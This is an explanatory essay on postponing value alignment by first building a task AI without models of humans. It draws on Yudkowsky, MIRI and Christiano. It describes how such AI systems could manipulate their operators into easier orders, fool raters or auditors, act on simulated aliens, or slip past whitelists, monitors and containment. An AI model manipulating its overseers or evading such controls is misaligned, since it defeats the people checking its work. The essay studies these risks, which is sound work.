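# Postponing value alignment by building AI without models of humans first

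## The two-step proposal and the assumptions it rests on

AI alignment is research that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. In most of this work, the system learns from what humans say, choose or approve of. Some researchers have argued that developers should first build an AI that is very capable in science and engineering but knows as little as possible about human minds. They would use it for a few bounded technical jobs, chosen because the results would leave the world much less exposed to dangerous AI. They would teach an AI human values later, when researchers have better tools and more time.

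*Pivotal act*, a page on the online reference work Arbital, gives an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote most of Arbital's pages on alignment. In the example, an AI can design and build molecular-scale machinery, but its makers have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. They order it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, fast and with few errors. The AI works out how to do this without simulating whole brains as test cases. It needs to know a great deal about tissue and computing hardware, but nothing about the fifty or so researchers who will be scanned. The researchers' copies run at 10,000 times normal speed, so each gets about 27 years per calendar day to think about how to align the next AI. They might still fail, but they would be working much faster than their competitors.

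The proposal combines ideas from several texts. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky set out the order of building a limited AI first and an AI that pursues human values second. MIRI (2017) also described a "two-step process" that begins with ending the immediate danger, but did not require the AI to be ignorant of human minds. Kumar and Garrabrant argued for that ignorance in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), but asked only for more research on it alongside the usual approaches.

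### The terms

A *human model* is whatever in an AI system lets it predict human judgement, feelings or behaviour. Developers may build one on purpose, or the system may learn one from its training data. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a network that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. A *human-model-free system* is an AI that its developers train and use so that it does as little human modelling as possible.

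*Value learning* means training an AI to use people's behaviour, statements or approval to work out what they want, and to act on what it learns. This requires a model of humans, so the proposal has to postpone it.

*Value alignment* means building an AI that goes beyond carrying out a bounded order and pursues what people would want on reflection. In Yudkowsky's version, "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI would do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could weigh all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of these improved people would agree. He gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from a refrigerator that holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you guess that your friend would ask for it after looking inside.

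A *task AI* carries out limited orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort, and sets no long-term goals of its own. If told to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops. In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky contrasts it with a "Sovereign", an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals. A task AI can stop to ask its users what they meant, and it needs only as much power as the task takes. Specifying one task is also probably much easier than specifying all of human value, though even "cure cancer" is hard to specify so that no patient dies of the cure. Yudkowsky thought that building a task AI instead of a Sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A task AI could still have detailed models of its users.

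A *decisive task*, or "pivotal act" in many sources, is a bounded piece of work whose result would greatly lower the danger from AI. Yudkowsky argues against using the term loosely. He compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red is decisive, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is very welcome but not decisive. By this standard, neither a cure for cancer nor a proof of the Riemann hypothesis qualifies.

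### How much an AI knows about people

Almost all useful AI contains some information about people, so "human-model-free" describes one end of a scale. A program that learns Go by playing against itself is close to that end. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules of a game and began by playing random moves. The rules determined who won each game, and a neural network learned to predict the result and to propose the moves that a search through possible continuations had favoured. Within 24 hours AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi, with a separate copy for each game. In Go it beat a version of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, by 60 games to 40.

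That training used no human games and no human approval. Yet the chess version of AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings and played them often. AlphaZero can therefore predict a little of what a strong human player will do, because a good move is good for anyone. It has no model of human psychology beyond that, so it could not tell a nervous opponent from a calm one.

AlphaFold, the protein structure predictor introduced in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), stands a short way along the scale. Its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held more than 170,000 structures, according to the review *Structural biology*. The data describe molecules, but people chose which molecules to study, and the selection retains some trace of their medical and scientific interests.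 It is hard to see how a system could learn to flatter a reviewer from such a trace.

A chat assistant is at the far end. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of human-written text, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. Predicting the next line of an argument or a love letter requires some understanding of the writer, and the judgements train the system directly on what people like. The result is *human-facing ability*, meaning skill at conversing with, advising, persuading or predicting people.

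A system's place on this scale depends on both its data and its task. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to form models of humans than one trained on human text and video. They also point out that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever set them. A science system trained on research papers would be hard to place, because the papers are about molecules and magnets, but people write them to convince other people.

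### Why value alignment looked like something to put off

Human values are complicated. Yudkowsky quotes the start of the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which begins with life, consciousness and activity, health and strength. He notes that 25 more items follow and adds that the list is certainly incomplete. An AI could instead learn what people approve of, but approval is only a proxy for what they want. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a pupil who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, so that the higher the marks, the less a teacher can tell from them about what the pupil knows. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. A mistake may also be permanent. Yudkowsky suggests that if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximise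 glorious deaths in battle, and later generations could not have reversed the order. He proposes that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more, but this makes the engineering harder still. The AI would already have to understand what its makers mean by phrases like "know more", and it would in turn need an underlying system for learning goals. He thought a task AI was the wiser first project if advanced AI was twenty years away or less.

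These judgements predate chat assistants. A 2026 assistant can discuss every entry in Frankena's list, so getting a description of human values into a machine looks easier than it did. The remaining problems are getting a powerful system to act on that description and working out what people would want on reflection, which they may not know themselves.

### The six assumptions

For the proposal to work, six things have to be true.

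1. Developers can get strong technical ability without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that some of the thinking skills people want from an AI may carry information about human preferences that nobody can easily separate out. The performance a developer gives up by leaving human models out is the *capability cost*.
2. Such a system is safer than one with human models. One argument concerns the *audit*, a check of the AI's output by people or programs that did not produce it: an AI that knows what its checkers like can please them with bad work.
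3. The system can perform a decisive task. A long record of useful work would not be enough.
4. The *operators*, the people who choose, state and check the tasks, can write a *specification* of the decisive task exact enough for a machine to check the result against it. They are also fit to choose the task. Yudkowsky notes that a task AI puts temptation in front of its users for as long as they use it, while a Sovereign tempts its makers chiefly during development.
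5. The restriction holds through the *restricted phase*, the period in which developers use only human-model-free systems at the highest level of ability, and researchers use that time to make progress on value alignment.
6. Developers can add human models safely afterwards.

If these six assumptions were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the plan would succeed about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80 per cent is only an illustration, and the assumptions are not independent, because some support one another and some are in tension.

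The AI needs technical ability (1) only to the extent that the decisive task (3) requires it. If being good at scanners is enough for the task, the AI does not need to be good at all of science. But an AI can have superhuman ability and still be unable to do anything decisive, as AlphaZero shows with board games.

The brain scanner is an example of the tension between the safety claim (2) and the demand for a specification (4). Arbital lists as an open problem how to tell an AI what counts as a faithful, non-psychotic simulation of a brain. Sanity is a fact about minds, so the AI would need some psychology to test for it. Giving it that knowledge would lose some of the safety the developers wanted, while withholding it would leave the operators to write the test themselves. Kumar and Garrabrant find it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague request to a correct specification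 without modelling humans.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, went further in a discussion with Yudkowsky beneath the Arbital page on task AI. He doubted that an AI could carry out instructions unless it could also predict its user well, since an order like "do no harm" depends on what the user would count as harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could avoid needless effects of every kind and report large effects for a human to check. It could then make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-run effect of AI burrito-making on society. He thought this was plausibly far easier than fully predicting what humans want. Christiano was sceptical that it was easier at all. If Christiano is right, a usable task AI needs the models that the proposal leaves out.

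Whether the restriction holds (5) depends partly on how much capability it sacrifices, since a smaller sacrifice is easier to keep up. It also depends on how long the task requires the restriction to last. If the decisive task stops anyone else from building a hostile superintelligence, the restriction is mostly unnecessary once the task is done. The brain scanner only speeds up research, so the restriction would have to last until the researchers inside had finished.

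Adding human models afterwards (6) depends on what researchers have learned during the restricted phase. It is also in tension with the safety claim (2). If the system was safe because it lacked human models, adding them removes the reason for trusting it. So the stronger the argument for leaving human models out, the more researchers need to learn before adding them.

### Postponing, abandoning and halting

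Abandoning value alignment would mean relying on task AIs permanently, with people choosing every goal. Christiano objected that a system which needs a human for each medium- or long-term decision would rapidly become impractical. Kumar and Garrabrant are concerned that giving everyone, or a few people, a superintelligent system that does not encode their values does not obviously lead to a future in which those values are realised. The plan therefore needs its second step, value alignment. Yudkowsky hoped that the members of a project could agree to this step before anyone knew whom the outcome would favour, and set up checks to hold their successors to it. Without some such commitment, people could keep postponing value alignment and end up abandoning it without ever deciding to, because there will always be another useful task to do first.

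A halt to all advanced AI differs from the two-step proposal because it would stop the successors of AlphaFold as well as those of the chat assistants. The proposal keeps only systems with human models below the highest level of ability. Science systems must keep advancing because one of them has to perform the decisive task. If powerful AI turns out to be dangerous even when it knows nothing about people, the proposal would have helped cause harm that a halt would have prevented. If such AI is safe enough to use, a halt gives up the scanner and whatever the researchers inside it might have worked out.

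## Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie: a task AI barred from modelling minds

Around 2015 Yudkowsky described a "behaviorist genie", a task AI that would know a great deal about matter and technology but very little about minds. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that follows orders, and "behaviorist" recalls psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who described what people did and avoided theories about what went on in their heads. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines such an AI as one that may model minds only with a whitelisted (explicitly approved) class of models.

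The genie could therefore have some models of humans, but only crude ones. For example, it might expect an operator to answer most questions within an hour, without knowing why the same operator takes longer on Mondays. Yudkowsky thought this was one of the few known restrictions that might make an AI safer to build and still leave it able to perform a decisive task.

### The hazards

The most familiar hazard is manipulation. Yudkowsky explains in *User manipulation* that a task AI will, by default, forecast more success in futures where its users give it easier orders. Suppose the operators want a brain scanner that makes at most one error per million cells. If the AI has a good model of the operators, persuading them to accept one error per thousand may be easier than building the scanner they asked for. An AI with no model of persuasion cannot plan this, although it might still produce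 persuasive wording by accident.

"Mindcrime" is Bostrom's term for moral harm that an AI does within its own computations. The best way to predict a person may be a model so detailed that it is also a person, able to suffer. The AI might run many such models for each real human and delete them when it has its answer. Even ordinary tasks could lead to this. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of reading a toaster oven's directions, which involves working out what their writer meant.

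Modelling alien minds creates a stranger hazard. Suppose the AI's goals define its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. A superintelligence far away in the universe could run a great many simulations of AIs like this one. If the AI concludes that it is probably in one of them, it will take whoever runs the simulation to be its programmer and start serving what it imagines that alien wants, even if no signal ever reaches Earth. Yudkowsky's remedy was an AI that does not think about distant superintelligences at all. In a comment on Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Christiano thought it futile to try to keep a sophisticated AI from considering something that humans can imagine. He preferred to treat the mistake as a failure of learning, since an AI that has wrongly predicted a hundred times that it is in a simulation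 should stop predicting it.

Yudkowsky also hoped that an AI with a poor grasp of minds, including its own, would find it somewhat harder to improve itself. The effect would probably be small, since faster chips and better search algorithms also make an AI more capable, and designing them takes no psychology. Removing all human text from the training data would do little to prevent self-improvement or stop the AI from modelling imagined aliens. It would help reduce manipulation and mindcrime against models of humans.

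### Two ways to build it

In one of the two broad kinds of design Yudkowsky saw, engineers build a cleanly structured AI, possibly able to modify itself, that notices when a problem is about to involve minds and hands it to a special set of permitted models. It would have to catch every attempt to model a human, or to model things that humans partly affect, such as traffic, prices or the temperature of an office. Yudkowsky allowed that the AI might need a richer model of its programmers, good enough to follow some of their intentions but too poor to manipulate them. It is hard to see where that line would fall, because knowing what people meant by an order is a large part of knowing what they would accept.

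The engineers would also need to certify that the permitted models are not people. Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that answers either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". A test that always answers "don't know" is perfectly safe but useless, so a useful test has to pass some complicated programs, and it could mistakenly pass one that contains a person. For example, if it passes every model of gravity, it also passes a model of an enormous arrangement of masses that works as a computer, and that computer could run a model of a person. An AI that needs good predictions about people but is barred from modelling them directly has a reason to end up with something like this. A self-modifying AI would also have to preserve all these restrictions each time it rewrote itself.

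The alternative is what Yudkowsky called a "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI. People understand its algorithms, and its power comes from a very large computing cluster. Its builders continuously watch both the AI and every problem it is trying to solve. They chose all the kinds of model it uses, so its models of humans are limited from the start, and the builders' remaining job is to stop it from making better ones elsewhere. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* uses calculators to illustrate why this is difficult. Humans cannot rewire their brains to do faster arithmetic, so they built calculators. An AI that cannot alter itself might likewise write a separate program to do the thinking it is not equipped for.

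Nobody knew whether such an AI could be the first to become capable of a decisive task. Yudkowsky wrote that this depended on how much capability an AI can gain by modifying itself, and at what stage. If the gains are large and come early, a project that gives them up needs a big lead or an agreement with its rivals.

### Approving subjects one at a time

In the known-algorithm design, human monitors could identify each new subject the AI takes up and decide whether to add it to the whitelist. For the brain scanner, they would presumably approve optics, heat flow and the chemistry of preserved tissue, and refuse the reading habits of safety reviewers. They would not need to define manipulation. Yudkowsky thought that leaving such subjects off the list might be most of what was needed to prevent it, provided that the AI never bypassed the list, even by accident.

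Whether to let the AI model neurons would be harder to decide. Anyone designing a scanner has to know how a neuron fires, but a good enough model of a very large number of connected neurons is a model of a mind. The monitors would have to choose how large a model to allow, without a theory for determining the right limit.

The reviewers might also have too much to read. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that tries to open a new human-modelling subject every second, when someone has to check each one by hand. At five minutes per check, the 86,400 checks a day would require 300 people at work at every moment, or 1,260 people on 40-hour weeks. A rich developer could pay for that, but keeping the reviewers alert would be harder, because each would handle about 25,000 requests a year and, if one in 10,000 were dangerous, should refuse only two or three.

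The procedure also assumes that an AI's knowledge is divided into separate subjects. Arbital's *Limited AGI* explains that a general AI has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody can simply set the two at different levels. The large neural networks of 2026 have this problem. Engineers know the full training algorithm, but they get no warning before a network uses something it has learned about people. For these systems, the nearest equivalent to a whitelist is the choice of training data, which a developer makes once, before the AI has done any work for a monitor to inspect.

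### What the restriction leaves unsolved

Yudkowsky made only modest claims for the restriction on its own. Developers of a behaviorist genie would still have to solve most of the problems of task AI, including how to make an AI accept correction and shutdown. An AI with poor models of humans would also have more trouble working out what an order means. He allowed that easier kinds of task AI might exist, and that there might be no class of models that is both useful and safe.

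In his comment on the design, Christiano called it improbable enough to ignore until researchers ran out of urgent problems. He would find it "shocking" if people gave up so much performance for safety. He also could not picture an AI that its developers could more or less control, but only until it started thinking about people. He thought such a system would have something deeply wrong with it that would cause trouble one way or another.

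This is a good argument against relying on the restriction alone. It is weaker against using the restriction as one precaution among several, because a faulty AI is easier to catch if it cannot predict its inspectors. Yudkowsky later used the restriction this way in a passage of fiction, reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. The passage lists more than a dozen principles for a limited AI built in a hurry, including bounded tasks, off-switches and a ban on modelling other minds accurately. It also includes a version of the whitelist, under which an AI working out how to build a molecular manipulator should not reason about its operators at the same time.

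### Asking the operators or predicting them

A genie with crude human models has to ask its operators when it does not know what they want. In a comment on the Arbital page on task AI, Christiano argued that a task AI would do better to guess. He was discussing any task AI that takes its short-term goals from people, whether or not it could model minds. But only an AI with good human models can guess well, so his argument bears directly on the disadvantage of leaving them out.

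Christiano's construction starts with a genie that is safe as long as humans are involved. Wherever that genie would consult a human, a modified version called the "pseudo-genie" does so only with a small probability. Otherwise it predicts the human's answer and acts as if the human had given it. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay by Christiano, gives one consultation in 100,000 as a possible rate. The real consultations supply training data and give the AI an actual event to predict. Because they are so rare, the human can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds.

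Christiano's weak claim was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it predicts inaccurately or the original genie would also have failed catastrophically. His strong claim was that, if the human behaves sensibly, an inaccurate prediction leads to catastrophe only when it is obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one exception, an AI that believes it is in a simulation and predicts accordingly. If he was right, asking protects people only from mistakes in prediction, which he expected to be mostly harmless. He concluded that asking added "relatively little safety at a great cost".

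### How the cost of asking grows

Most of the human effort comes from consultations that lead to more consultations. To decide whether to approve a plan, an operator may need help from other AI systems. Those are genies too, so they consult other humans, who may need help in turn. Christiano expected human effort to grow exponentially, well beyond a hundredfold increase.

Suppose that each decision requires *b* further human judgements, that each of those requires *b* more, and that this continues for *d* levels. The total, including the original decision, is

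1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

The table gives this total for a few illustrative values, with the working time if each judgement takes ten minutes.

| Levels of consultation | 2 per judgement | 5 per judgement | 10 per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (30 minutes) | 6 (1 hour) | 11 (under 2 hours) |
| 3 | 15 (2.5 hours) | 156 (26 hours) | 1,111 (185 hours) |
| 5 | 63 (10.5 hours) | 3,906 (651 hours) | 111,111 (18,519 hours) |

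With five levels and ten consultations at each, a single decision takes more than nine working years. Extra staff would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. The pseudo-genie avoids almost all of that work. With five consultations at each of five levels, and a real human answering one consultation in 100,000, it needs a person about once every 26 decisions.

The growth is exponential only if each judgement leads, on average, to more than one other. If the average is 0.8, the total never exceeds five, however many levels there are (1/(1 − 0.8) = 5). Operators can lower the average by reusing earlier answers, by choosing tasks that resemble things they already understand, or by letting a program check the result when they have an exact specification. Unfamiliar technology raises the average, and a decisive task is likely to involve a lot of it.

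The number of decisions also matters. Suppose the brain scanner requires 200 decisions by the operators. With five consultations at each of three levels, these would take 5,200 hours, or less than three working years, which is little for a project of this importance. With ten consultations at each of five levels, they would take about 1,850 working years, or one year for a staff of 1,850. A government could conceivably manage even this if nobody else were about to finish first. An economy that relied on genies indefinitely would face such decisions constantly. Christiano's objection is therefore a stronger argument against permanent reliance on task AI than against a short restricted phase involving one or two jobs.

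### What a prediction can miss

The case for having the AI ask its user depends on how its guesses go wrong. Christiano thought that even a weak model of people would rule out the worst guesses, since it takes only a very vague understanding of humans to guess that they would not order their own deaths. In another essay on Arbital, he pictured the right behaviour at the centre of a "massive crater" of behaviours that are good enough. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater will ask the user what to do and refrain from manipulation, which will eventually lead it to the right behaviour.

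Yudkowsky (2015), replying on 31 December, mostly accepted the weak claim but expected that most genies worth building could not predict their operators reliably at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts that the human will say "red" again, which is reasonable given its data but obviously wrong to anyone who can see inside. The barrels represent the parts of human judgement that earlier answers do not settle. The operators most need to be present in such cases, but the AI may have no sign that it has reached one.

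He also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose an operator makes some important remark at least once in every 100 rounds of orders. In any single round, the most likely prediction is that the operator will not make it. An AI that always acts on the most likely prediction will go through all 100 rounds without the remark, and the result could be disastrous even though each guess was reasonable. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to answer that a good predictor would predict the remark by the hundredth round. But a predictor with gaps might still miss it, and in a long decline over a million simulated rounds there might be no last round at which the omission stands out.

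Christiano's suggested rate of consultation, one in 100,000, makes this worse, because the chance that a real human answers at least once in 100 rounds is then about 0.1 per cent. At one in 100, it is 63 per cent. In the earlier example with 3,906 judgements per decision, the higher rate would leave about 39 for real people, or six and a half hours of work instead of 651. Developers could also choose a rate between always and almost never asking, and raise it when the stakes are high. But the barrels example shows that an AI cannot be trusted to recognise every high-stakes moment, so the operators would have to specify some of the occasions in advance.

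A different danger arises when an AI searches for a plan that people will approve. Yudkowsky feared that the AI would correctly predict the operator's approval, but that the operator would approve by mistake and the plan would kill them. Ryan Carey, another commenter, made a similar point about the crater. He found it reassuring if the AI picks from the range of things humans normally do, but much less so if it searches hard for the highest-scoring action. Showing the plan to a real person does not help if the AI has selected one whose flaws that person will miss. A behaviorist genie cannot do this on purpose, which is the best reason for combining the two precautions of preventing an AI from predicting its reviewers and requiring it to show them its plans.

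### How much a burrito-maker has to know

Yudkowsky answered Christiano with the example of a cautious burrito-making AI, which avoids unnecessary effects and reports large ones. He thought it more than 50 per cent likely that an AI able to judge harm for itself would be a lot harder to build than this one. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. In that case, going from a cautious genie to an AI that pursues human values might add only 1 per cent to the difficulty.

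Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly comparing different things. Yudkowsky compared the genie with an AI that decides on its own what is good in the long run. Christiano's pseudo-genie only predicts the next instruction. To make lunch, it has to guess that the user wants a burrito and would object to a kitchen fire, but it doesn't need the user's views on the future of cooking. The burrito example therefore shows less than Yudkowsky wanted when the genie is compared with the pseudo-genie.

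The burrito example still shows that an AI can do some useful things with hardly any human model. It can do much of this task with a few sample burritos and a rule to stay close to them. Telling it to avoid "unnecessary" side effects is harder, because using the last egg in the house, heating the kitchen and waking the baby are all side effects of making lunch, and they can't be ranked by physics alone. Yudkowsky knew that a crude rule would backfire, because an AI told to minimise its impact might try to freeze the whole universe. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* gives a medical example, in which the AI cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient dies, so that the cure changes as little as possible.

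An AI that cannot rank side effects has to report too many of them, which Yudkowsky accepted for the sake of caution. Every needless report takes up an operator's time, and adds to the consultations per judgement if the operator needs help to understand it. Leaving out human models therefore increases the burden that Christiano complained about. The increase is trivial for a burrito, but it could be most of the work for a machine that scans human brains, whose side effects nobody has seen before.

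Christiano wanted the AI to learn from human judgements which side effects matter. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink without filling the universe with pink cars. In an Arbital discussion of the same example, Christiano suggested that people should reject plans with huge side effects until the AI learned to avoid them. He said that how hard this would be was an empirical question, and that hand-written rules had a poor record compared with learning. The behaviour of chat assistants has since supported his view in everyday cases. They can usually tell what a user would object to about lunch, for example, without needing a hand-written definition of harm.

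Yudkowsky feared that no experiment would settle the matter before it became critical. A system might do perfectly on test problems that resemble its training and fail on the first one that does not. He did not object to trying both approaches in parallel.

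## MIRI's 2017 plan: what the delay is for and who gives the orders meanwhile

In December 2017 MIRI described how a task AI might fit into a good future. It started from the outcome it wanted, asked how that outcome was most likely to come about, and repeated the question until it reached something people could already do. This produced a chain of eight conditions, each dependent on those below it.

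1. Humanity works out what the best long-run future would be and brings it about.
2. Before that comes a *stable period*, in which people acquire the knowledge and abilities they need to reach good conclusions about the long run.
3. Before the stable period can begin, the *acute risk period* has to end. This is the time when somebody could destroy the world soon after learning how to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's).
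4. Ending it takes a risk-reducing technology.
5. The likeliest way to get one soon enough is to have a task AI automate a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering.
6. Somebody therefore has to build a "minimal aligned AGI".
7. The builders need a lead over everyone else, a sound organisation and a good account of how their system solves problems.
8. Leading researchers have to steer AI, early on, towards designs that people can understand and align.

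Conditions 3 to 6 correspond to the first step of the two-step proposal, and conditions 1 and 2 to the second. MIRI chose this order because of time pressure. It expected hurried, irreversible decisions about the long-term future to be catastrophically wrong. Yudkowsky thought that the period in which only a few groups had AGI would last three months to two years at best, and that one of them would have to end the danger in that time. A group might finish an engineering job in two years but would be unlikely to finish a theory of what everyone should want.

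### What "minimal" means

Some readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", an AI on which the developers had done as little safety work as they could get away with. In *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and also give it no more ability than the job requires, because each extra ability has to be aligned and adds another way to fail. He also corrected readers who thought MIRI intended to build the AI itself. The chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and MIRI's own research concerned the eighth condition.

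A commenter asked Bensinger about running a system with an unsolved problem at a scale too small for the problem to appear. He replied that developers who had to rely heavily on this with their first AGI were probably in a really bad state, since the system should also fail safely if it turned out much smarter than they intended. He had more hope for an AI that never searches for solutions to problems its developers don't want solved than for one that searches and fails because they gave it too little hardware.

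MIRI wanted to limit capabilities in general. Its plan did not mention human models, but barring them is one way to do that. One way to bar them is to give the AI little data about people, but it may still look for ways to influence its operators and merely be bad at it, which resembles the approach Bensinger distrusted. Yudkowsky's whitelist is closer to the approach Bensinger liked, although nobody knows how to apply a whitelist to a large neural network.

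Bensinger made the connection to human models in 2022, in the comments beneath Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a November 2017 document that MIRI had just released. If developers had to rush and would get their AI only 95 per cent right, he wanted it to be a low-impact AI that does not model its operators, because he thought a near miss with an AI that pursues human values carried a much larger risk of suffering on an enormous scale. He also suggested an AI that thinks only about structures smaller than ten micrometres, or about the contents of a five-cubic-foot box. Someone objected that an AI which optimises one box very hard and ignores everything else could still do terrible damage outside it, for example through waste heat. Bensinger agreed that this would be frightening with an extremely powerful system, but he thought that with a weaker one, sealing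 the box, putting it in Antarctica or on the Moon, and watching for toxic waste would add some safety. He said he did not know what research would let anyone restrict an AI's thoughts in this way.

### What the stable period should supply

MIRI hoped that during the stable period decision-makers would develop better judgement, insight and reasoning skills, and researchers would completely solve alignment for AI that acts on its own. Bensinger expected that solving alignment would take decades of experience with working AGI, because early systems would have bugs and limitations. He thought it would also take the equivalent of centuries of progress on questions such as how human brains encode morality.

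He compared the stable period to the "long reflection" proposed by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, in which humanity, once safe, takes its time deciding what to do with its future before doing anything irreversible. He thought the periods they mentioned were far too long. If researchers' minds could run on fast computers, as in the brain-scanner example, he expected a few calendar years to be enough.

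Fast minds would speed up only some of the work planned for this period. Bensinger also hoped that the operators of a task AI would hold a long debate with the rest of the world about what the second AI should do, and people taking part at normal speed would need at least a year or so. Copied researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would experience that year as 10,000 years, and would probably settle their own views long before the public finished its first round of comments.

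### Why Yudkowsky kept extrapolated volition for a second AI

Coherent extrapolated volition was Yudkowsky's answer to what the second AI should do. The AI would act only where people's better-informed wishes agree. If nearly everyone agreed that they did not want an AI to turn them into paperclips but disagreed about pizza toppings, the AI would prevent the first and not intervene in the second. Arbital compares people who commit to this procedure in advance to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but both accept the experimental method. Yudkowsky still thought that building such an AI was a poor first project, because the mission is open-ended, the goal is complicated and strange, and the developers would have to get it right the first time they built something smarter than themselves.

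An error in one detail supports his caution. As a way of weighing conflicting wishes, he had pointed to Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates bargain over the outcome. In Bostrom's original version, the delegates compare any deal with a lottery that makes one of them dictator. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning, which he credited to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would create heaven. If heaven is worth 1, then the lottery is worth

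0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to an ordinary person. This is worse than getting nothing at all. The 1 per cent could therefore demand everything in return for doing no harm, and the other 99 per cent would do better to agree. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss this point, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement extrapolated volition.

### The argument for working out values first

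Mitchell Porter, a commenter on *Six Dimensions*, argued for the opposite order. He wanted researchers to finish the theory of extrapolated volition and spread it widely before anyone built AGI, so that whoever built it first would know what to do. MIRI's order required flawed people to use superhuman power for a long time without doing anything disastrous. Porter thought that a few people who used an obedient AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one would become a kind of world government and would be greatly tempted to use the AI for other things. He doubted that the theory would take decades, since AI could help with it, and he considered a formal scheme by June Ku very promising.

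Bensinger replied that he could imagine endorsing this plan if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he put most of his probability on scenarios more like 8 or 25 years. He distinguished aligning an AI with extrapolated volition from "strawberry alignment", his term for enough alignment to have an AI safely place on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to the level of cells, but not molecules. He thought strawberry alignment was vastly easier, and close to what a decisive task would need. He also pointed out that a task AI lets people wait but doesn't oblige them to, so they could go ahead at once if the theory of values turned out to be easy. An AI that went straight to extrapolated volition would also take charge of the world's future, but its makers would have spent less time choosing the direction.

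The option to wait is valuable only if the people who have it use it well, and Porter doubted they would. His own plan has a simpler weakness. It needs a finished theory before AGI arrives, and nobody had one by December 2026. AI systems have become much better at helping with research since he wrote, but they can help with task AI as well as with the theory.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, questioned whether the strawberry task was easier. She expected that what an agent wants would have a fairly short mathematical description, whereas "without undesirable side effects" is much more complex than it sounds. Yudkowsky answered that humans do not have a neat set of goals to copy. Developers would have to learn human preferences from data gathered while the AI was still safe, then rely on what they had learned when it was far more intelligent and had options nobody had considered. Asking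 people to rate the AI's behavior would not solve this, because such an AI could fool the raters or disassemble them.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed with Kosoy that nobody could realistically define limited impact without a lot of information about human values. This is a serious objection to the version of the plan that avoids human models, because it withholds that information from the machine. Another reply to Bensinger's figure of 95 per cent was that an estimate of human values could be disastrous if it were wildly wrong in 5 per cent of situations, though one that was 5 per cent off everywhere would do reasonably well.

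The two orders of work are partly compatible, because some people could study human values while others build the first powerful AI. They still have to decide what that AI should do if the theory of human values is unfinished. A bounded task seems like the better choice in that case, provided that its side effects can be kept within limits its operators understand.

### How anyone would know that the wait was over

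MIRI's plan has no test for when the stable period should end. It refers to "robustly good conclusions", but people would have to use their own judgement to decide whether that judgement had become good enough. *The Problem*, MIRI's later argument for halting AI development, makes going ahead conditional on a scientific consensus that humanity can do so without destroying itself. A survey of scientists could check whether that consensus exists, but a consensus on safety would not settle what the second AI should pursue.

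People could at least inspect what a proposed extrapolation would lead to before letting an AI act on it. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks might look at the result, be horrified that it contains no glorious deaths in battle, and override it. If they refused on principle to look, they might miss a fault in the mechanism that would turn their world into paperclips. One suggested compromise is to have a single volunteer inspect the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop". The volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that no other information gets out.

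If a project needs a dozen attempts to pass the test, the attempt that passes probably still has flaws that the test cannot detect. A test like this can therefore be used once or twice to catch a gross failure, but it cannot certify that people have finished reflecting.

Without a test, the operators have to weigh the benefits of more reflection against the risks of waiting. Bensinger accepted that waiting longer would at some point do more harm than good, but he did not expect the operators to become corrupt or make an irreversible mistake just because they had waited five extra years. Whether he was right depends on how likely either is in any one year, a risk the table assumes is constant.

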